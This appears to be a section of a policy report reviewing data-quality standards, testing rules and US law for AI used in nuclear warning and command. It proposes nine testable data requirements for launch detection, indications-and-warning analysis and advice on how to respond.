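The main international standard on the quality of training data is ISO/IEC 5259, a series published since 2024. It defines measures such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness, but users set their own targets. To measure representativeness, an organisation compares its data with the population they are meant to represent. A developer of launch-detection software could compare the rocket types in its recordings with the types known to exist. For software that judges whether a nuclear attack is in preparation, the population would be nuclear attacks, so the developer would have nothing to compare the data with.

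In May 2025, American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies issued guidance on the narrower problem of how to stop people from tampering with data. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), lists ten practices. It recommends that organisations log the origin of their data and every later change in a record that nobody can rewrite. It also recommends that they calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one label, and have whoever revises the data sign the revision. It calls for repeating verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model.

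These practices protect against tampering but not against error. If an insider mislabels a launch and signs the record, the signature will still be valid. The guidance has a similar gap for purchased base models. Their developers should certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a developer who never noticed 250 poisoned documents could honestly sign. The guidance is partly meant for owners of national security systems, which include military command networks, but it is voluntary. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages them to review it.

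The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and it describes the limits of known defences. A team hired to test a nuclear warning system by attacking it could use the taxonomy as a checklist, but it doesn't define how well the system must withstand those attacks to pass.

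European aviation guidance gives more detail on the evidence a developer should produce. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out a process called learning assurance. The developer first describes the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work, such as weather, altitude and light. The developer then has to show that the data cover this domain, keep test data separate, and monitor whether inputs stay inside the domain once the system is in service. The guidance applies to models that stop learning before approval. EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025.

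In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators of civil nuclear power published joint principles for AI. The principles suggest judging an application by the consequences of its failure and by how much autonomy it has. They are not binding and do not apply to weapons, but the two criteria are useful for assessing nuclear warning software. Such software would have little autonomy, because people make the decision, but its failure could be catastrophic. Its low autonomy is not very reassuring, because officers have only two or three minutes to question its output.

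### Defence rules on testing

Britain's JSP 936, a directive from November 2024, is binding throughout the Ministry of Defence. It requires project teams to manage the risks of AI and test it from design to retirement, but lets each project set its own acceptable error rate.

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons and new tests after software changes. It applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a program that interprets satellite data or drafts advice. A December 2024 Pentagon manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems is more relevant, because the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, already evaluates the warning satellites. However, Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the latest Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

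### Air Force rules for nuclear weapon software

The most demanding public rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a mandatory manual amended in 2022. Some details may have changed since, because the Air Force expected to publish a rewrite later in 2025, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

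The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon. For the strictest check, the programme office appoints a verification team that is independent of the developer in its management, funding and technical work. The team looks for sabotage as well as mistakes and tests the software with data that represent real use. It then compares the delivered software bit for bit with the version it verified. The team may not share its test methods with the developer, and the developer may not hire team members for the same work for at least three years.

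Some of the technical rules address problems familiar from nuclear warning. Internal commands must use bit patterns that two flipped bits cannot turn into another valid command. A similar rule for NORAD's messages would probably have stopped the chip fault of June 1980 from turning one valid message into another, since changing a binary 0 to a 2 takes only one bit. Under the manual, when a weapon system combines two independent navigation sources based on different physical phenomena, each source may need less checking, but the software that combines them would most likely need the strictest check. The same reasoning applies to the software that combines infrared and radar reports.

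Machine learning systems would struggle to meet several of the rules. One is that all source code, including code generated by another program, should be easy for reviewers to understand and audit. A neural network's source code may be short and clear, but its behaviour depends on millions or billions of fitted numbers. These would probably count as software, because the manual's definition includes external parameters and data files, yet nobody can audit them line by line. Developers may use commercial software only if its source code is available and they have fully reviewed it, which would exclude the leading commercial language models because their makers keep the code secret. A model that keeps learning in service might also violate the ban on software that modifies its own instructions.

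However, most decision support is outside the manual's scope. The rules cover the signals sent from "human intent", the action of an authorised person, to the weapon. Software for planning aircraft missions is exempt because an operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data. A program that influences which target the operator enters could therefore be exempt from the checks that apply to the equipment that carries out the order.

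The manual also does not specify what error rate is acceptable. For example, developers have to define their own maximum rate for recoverable faults that affect critical signals.

### American law and strategy since 2024

Congress addressed AI in nuclear command in the defence act for fiscal 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checking that orders are genuine and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The section also lists early-warning networks and planning among the areas where AI could help. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and "ensures" that it will strengthen human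 decision-making. "Ensures" is too strong, because the section contains no test, penalty or data requirement, and its rule on human action covers how people carry out a decision, not the information that led to it.

The Biden administration had gone further in October 2024, when a framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The framework also required agencies to assess the quality of the data behind high-impact AI. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". This appears to have ended the public ban on removing humans from actions critical to informing the president's decision. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although its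 classified annex may.

NSPM-11 orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure it is reliable and robust. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is demanding for a learning system, but it sets no numerical threshold. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard testing methods for review before any publication. A new edition of Directive 3000.09 was due a month earlier.

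The memorandum also requires agencies to prevent suppliers from materially changing a model without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help stop updates from bypassing tests. Agencies must also set up shared exchanges of data and models, which could ease the shortage of data. But if engineers trained two warning channels on data from the same exchange, errors in that data could affect both.

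The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 puts more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and he wanted the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. According to Liang, he also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The strategy treats slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect AI. That may be reasonable for office work, where a bad draft does little harm, but a month of live data would be far too little to test a replacement model for nuclear warning. The Air Force manual is a departmental rule, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, though there is no public sign that it has.

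The defence act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, is more specific about security. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes a department-wide AI security policy and a framework of standards against tampering, data theft and supply chain risks. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI?*, the Pentagon must write that framework into its procurement rules, making it binding on contractors. This is probably the most likely way for data provenance records to become compulsory for suppliers of NC3 software. LawAI also highlights the act's framework for assessing and overseeing AI models.

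None of this is specific to nuclear command. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the AI provisions are in the part of the act on cyberspace. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act's nuclear provisions, *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, does not mention AI in nuclear command.

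Congress may go further for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also require systems to work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and create a database of failures and near misses. A separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft would not. The House version of the act leaves more to the Pentagon. On 17 November 2026, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the act's future as uncertain.

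| Document | Binding on | Limit on errors | Reach into NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Users set targets | Only by a ministry's choice |
| NSA and partners' guidance | Nobody | None | Owners of military networks may apply it |
| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | None | Usable as a checklist |
| EASA concept paper | Nobody yet | Developers justify their own | None; civil aviation |
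| Civil nuclear principles | Nobody | None | None; civil facilities |
| JSP 936 | British Ministry of Defence | Projects decide | Covers defence AI in general |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon | None | Weapons, not decision support |
| Department of the Air Force manual | Air Force and Space Force programmes | Developers define some rates | Weapon control, little decision support |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | States American policy | None | Yes, but without data requirements |
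| Security framework, fiscal 2026 | Contractors, once in procurement rules | Not public | Possible, through suppliers |

### Nine requirements drawn from the evidence

The following set of requirements combines ideas from these documents with lessons from the failures described in earlier sections. No government has adopted it. Each requirement comes with a test that a system could fail.

| Requirement | Failure it answers | Possible test |
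|---|---|---|
| Stated range of operating conditions | Targeting software that was 25% right at an unfamiliar angle | Outsiders propose conditions, developers declare which are in range, and testers try those |
| Coverage of crisis conditions | Peacetime data that cannot show what changes in war | Leave one whole crisis or war out of training and test on it |
| Verified labels | Alarming KGB reports written to satisfy headquarters | Two people label the same sample separately |
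| Provenance and custody | Poisoned documents in the training data | Alter records in a copy and see whether the checks find them |
| Separation of exercise from live data | NORAD's false alarm of 1979 | Send exercise data towards an isolated copy of the live system |
| Independent data for redundant channels | Infrared and radar models with shared errors | Compare the origins of their data and count joint errors |
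| Drift monitoring | Maven's fall from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines | Alter inputs gradually and time the first alert |
| Abstention on unfamiliar inputs | Moon echoes taken for missiles | Present object types left out of training and count the "unknown" answers |
| Retesting after updates | Retrained models with equal scores but different behaviour | An independent team tests on events that developers have never seen |

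The stated range prevents developers from explaining away a failure by calling the conditions unusual. But if a system had only peacetime data, the range its developers could honestly state would end when a crisis began, and officers would have to stop relying on it just when the ministry most wanted to use it.

Checking labels twice can remove many careless errors and some sabotage. If two officers separately label 10,000 records, choosing between two possible labels, and each gets 2% wrong at random, they would disagree about 392 records, which a third could review, and agree on the wrong label for only four. They would agree on many more wrong labels if both relied on the same mistaken intelligence report. Labellers therefore also need separate evidence, such as tracking data that show where a missile landed.

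Exercise data can corrupt a learning system even if they never appear on a live screen. Realistic simulated attack data caused the false alarm of 9 November 1979, so the correct label for the event is "no attack". If engineers added the recording to the training data with that label, the model would learn that a full-scale attack pattern can be harmless. If they labelled it "attack", the model would learn the scenario writer's idea of a war. Engineers therefore have to identify exercises in old archives as well as in live messages, and some old recordings may not be reliably marked as exercises.

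Data records also help establish whether two channels are independent. Their suppliers may buy simulated launches from the same contractor without knowing that they share a source. If both keep a full history of their data, an auditor can find the overlap before any test reveals a joint error. The purchaser still has to test both channels on the same events, because two separate simulators may share a false assumption about decoys.

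A drift monitor compares live data with the training data. If 2% of the harmless events used to train the invented satellite classifier were brighter than 8, engineers should expect one or two that bright among the 83 events in a month. Seven or more would occur by chance less than once in 500 months, so that many would be a good reason to investigate. But a monthly count would be too slow for a crisis that develops in hours. It also would not detect a change in what the same act means, as with the wartime cyberattack in CNA's example.

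A test of abstention has to measure the extra work it creates for the crew, because software that answered "unknown" every time would score perfectly on unfamiliar objects. Testers would therefore also count how many ordinary events the software referred to officers, at both peacetime and crisis volumes.

The Air Force rule against sharing test methods with developers would be valuable for retesting because it would stop them from tuning a model to the test. But even a secret set of test events becomes less useful each time it is reused, because developers learn a little from each pass or fail. Testers would need a steady supply of new events, which are much easier to get for rocket launches than for nuclear crises.

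### Applying the requirements to three functions

The same nine requirements separate functions for which the data could be good enough from those for which they could not.

| Requirement | Launch detection | Indications-and-warning analysis | Advice on response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated range | Yes: rocket types, weather, sun angles | Partly: sources and regions, but not an opponent's future choices | In words only |
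| Crisis coverage | Partly: launches in conventional wars | Partly: crises that ended without nuclear use | No |
| Verified labels | Yes | For movements, rarely for intentions | No |
| Provenance | Yes | Partly: open sources and bought models are hard to trace | Partly: for a ministry's own documents |
| Exercise separation | Yes | Partly: a rival's exercises may be disguised preparations | Possible, but would leave few examples |
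| Independent channels | Yes, at some cost | Partly: agencies may repeat one source | Doubtful: models share web text |
| Drift monitoring | Yes | For inputs, not for changes in meaning | For inputs only |
| Abstention | Yes, and testable | Partly | No known answer to test it against |
| Retesting | Yes | For factual tasks | For consistency, not for good judgement |

Developers of launch-detection software could meet most of the requirements, though it would take years and a lot of money. The main gap is coverage of crises, which real data can narrow. Iran fired roughly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in a single attack in October 2024, so recordings of large salvos probably exist. But those missiles had shorter ranges than missiles aimed at the United States would have, and Iran was not attacking American warning satellites at the same time. Engineers would still depend on simulation for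 an attack that also blinds sensors.

In indications-and-warning analysis, narrowing the question can make an untestable task testable. Nobody can label past weeks with the true probability of nuclear attack, but analysts can go back to the images and count whether more mobile launchers left their bases this week than in any week of the past five years. Software that made this comparison could meet the requirements on labels, drift and retesting reasonably well. An analyst would then have to decide what the movement meant, using evidence about the rival's politics and plans that the software might not have.

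A program limited to counting launchers cannot combine weak signs that no analyst would connect, which is part of the promised benefit of AI. A ministry could let software suggest such connections as long as it showed the evidence for each one and gave no probability of attack. Analysts could then check the evidence, but nobody could measure how often the suggestions would lead them to the right conclusion about intent.

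The data missing for advice on how to respond cannot exist, because a label would have to show which advice led to the better outcome, and history contains only the outcome of the choice that leaders made. For example, John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade in October 1962, and no archive can show what would have happened after an air strike. War games do provide outcomes for different choices, but those outcomes come from the designers' rules or the umpires' judgement. Removing exercise data to keep the training set authentic would therefore leave a model with hardly any examples of nuclear decisions.

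Parts of the task can still be tested. Software can check whether a proposed strike uses available weapons, whether a plan relies on an outdated target location, or whether an adviser's summary left out a report. Officers can verify the answers to these questions, preferably before a crisis, but they have no such answer to check for the choice between striking and waiting. Human advisers cannot meet the data requirements for that choice either, but a ministry would still have no measured performance to justify trusting the model.

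### Which uses to permit

One position is to keep AI out of certain functions altogether. Of the American proposals, the Senate committee's draft covers the decision to launch, while Gillibrand's bill would also cover targeting. Saltini's proposed moratorium would depend on the model's risk as well as its function. The lack of outcome data is a good argument for excluding AI from advice on response, since no test before a war could show that the advice was sound. A clear ban is also easier to explain to a rival government than a long list of test conditions.

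A ban on AI "in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) could miss outside systems that affect nuclear decisions. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo was not part of nuclear command, yet a similar report about warheads could change how officers interpreted an alarm. A ban could also keep out useful software. For example, excluding a classifier that recognises sunlit cloud would make false alarms more likely if the classifier was better than the software it was meant to replace.

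Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, argues in his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that each application should be judged separately, by features such as the time available for human review. This approach fits the evidence better than a single rule for all of NC3, because a filter for cloud reflections and a system that advises on retaliation have little in common. It would probably favour trials of the filter alongside existing software.

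Case-by-case judgement has two weaknesses of its own. The military office that wants a tool may also be the one that assesses it, though independent verification like the Air Force's could reduce that problem. Separately approved tools may also depend on the same base model. Officials might sensibly approve one language model to translate intercepts, another to summarise them and a third to compare the summaries with satellite images. If all three came from the same base model, the officer relying on them would have much less independent evidence than three separate tools would seem to provide. Someone would have to review the whole chain each time a tool was added.

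General Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that US Strategic Command favours adopting machine learning while leaving the decision to people. This would address a real problem, since officers already depend on computers and cannot read every sensor report themselves. Supporters can also point to the crews who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes. Without modernisation, crews would have to keep using older software, which also has faults.

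Leaving the decision to a human would offer much less protection if an AI summary replaced the direct sensor data that those crews used to check their displays. The case for adopting AI with humans still deciding is therefore stronger when officers keep the original evidence, practise using it and have time to disagree with the software. Launch warning allows little time, and officers may have no independent evidence that the software's advice on how to respond is good.

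Supporters of all three positions could probably accept a well-tested filter that helps officers examine routine detections. They would find it harder to agree on software for indications-and-warning analysis, because it may combine facts, guesses and a persuasive account of an enemy's intentions in one report. The Senate committee's proposed ban would not settle this dispute, because accepting such a report is not a decision to launch.
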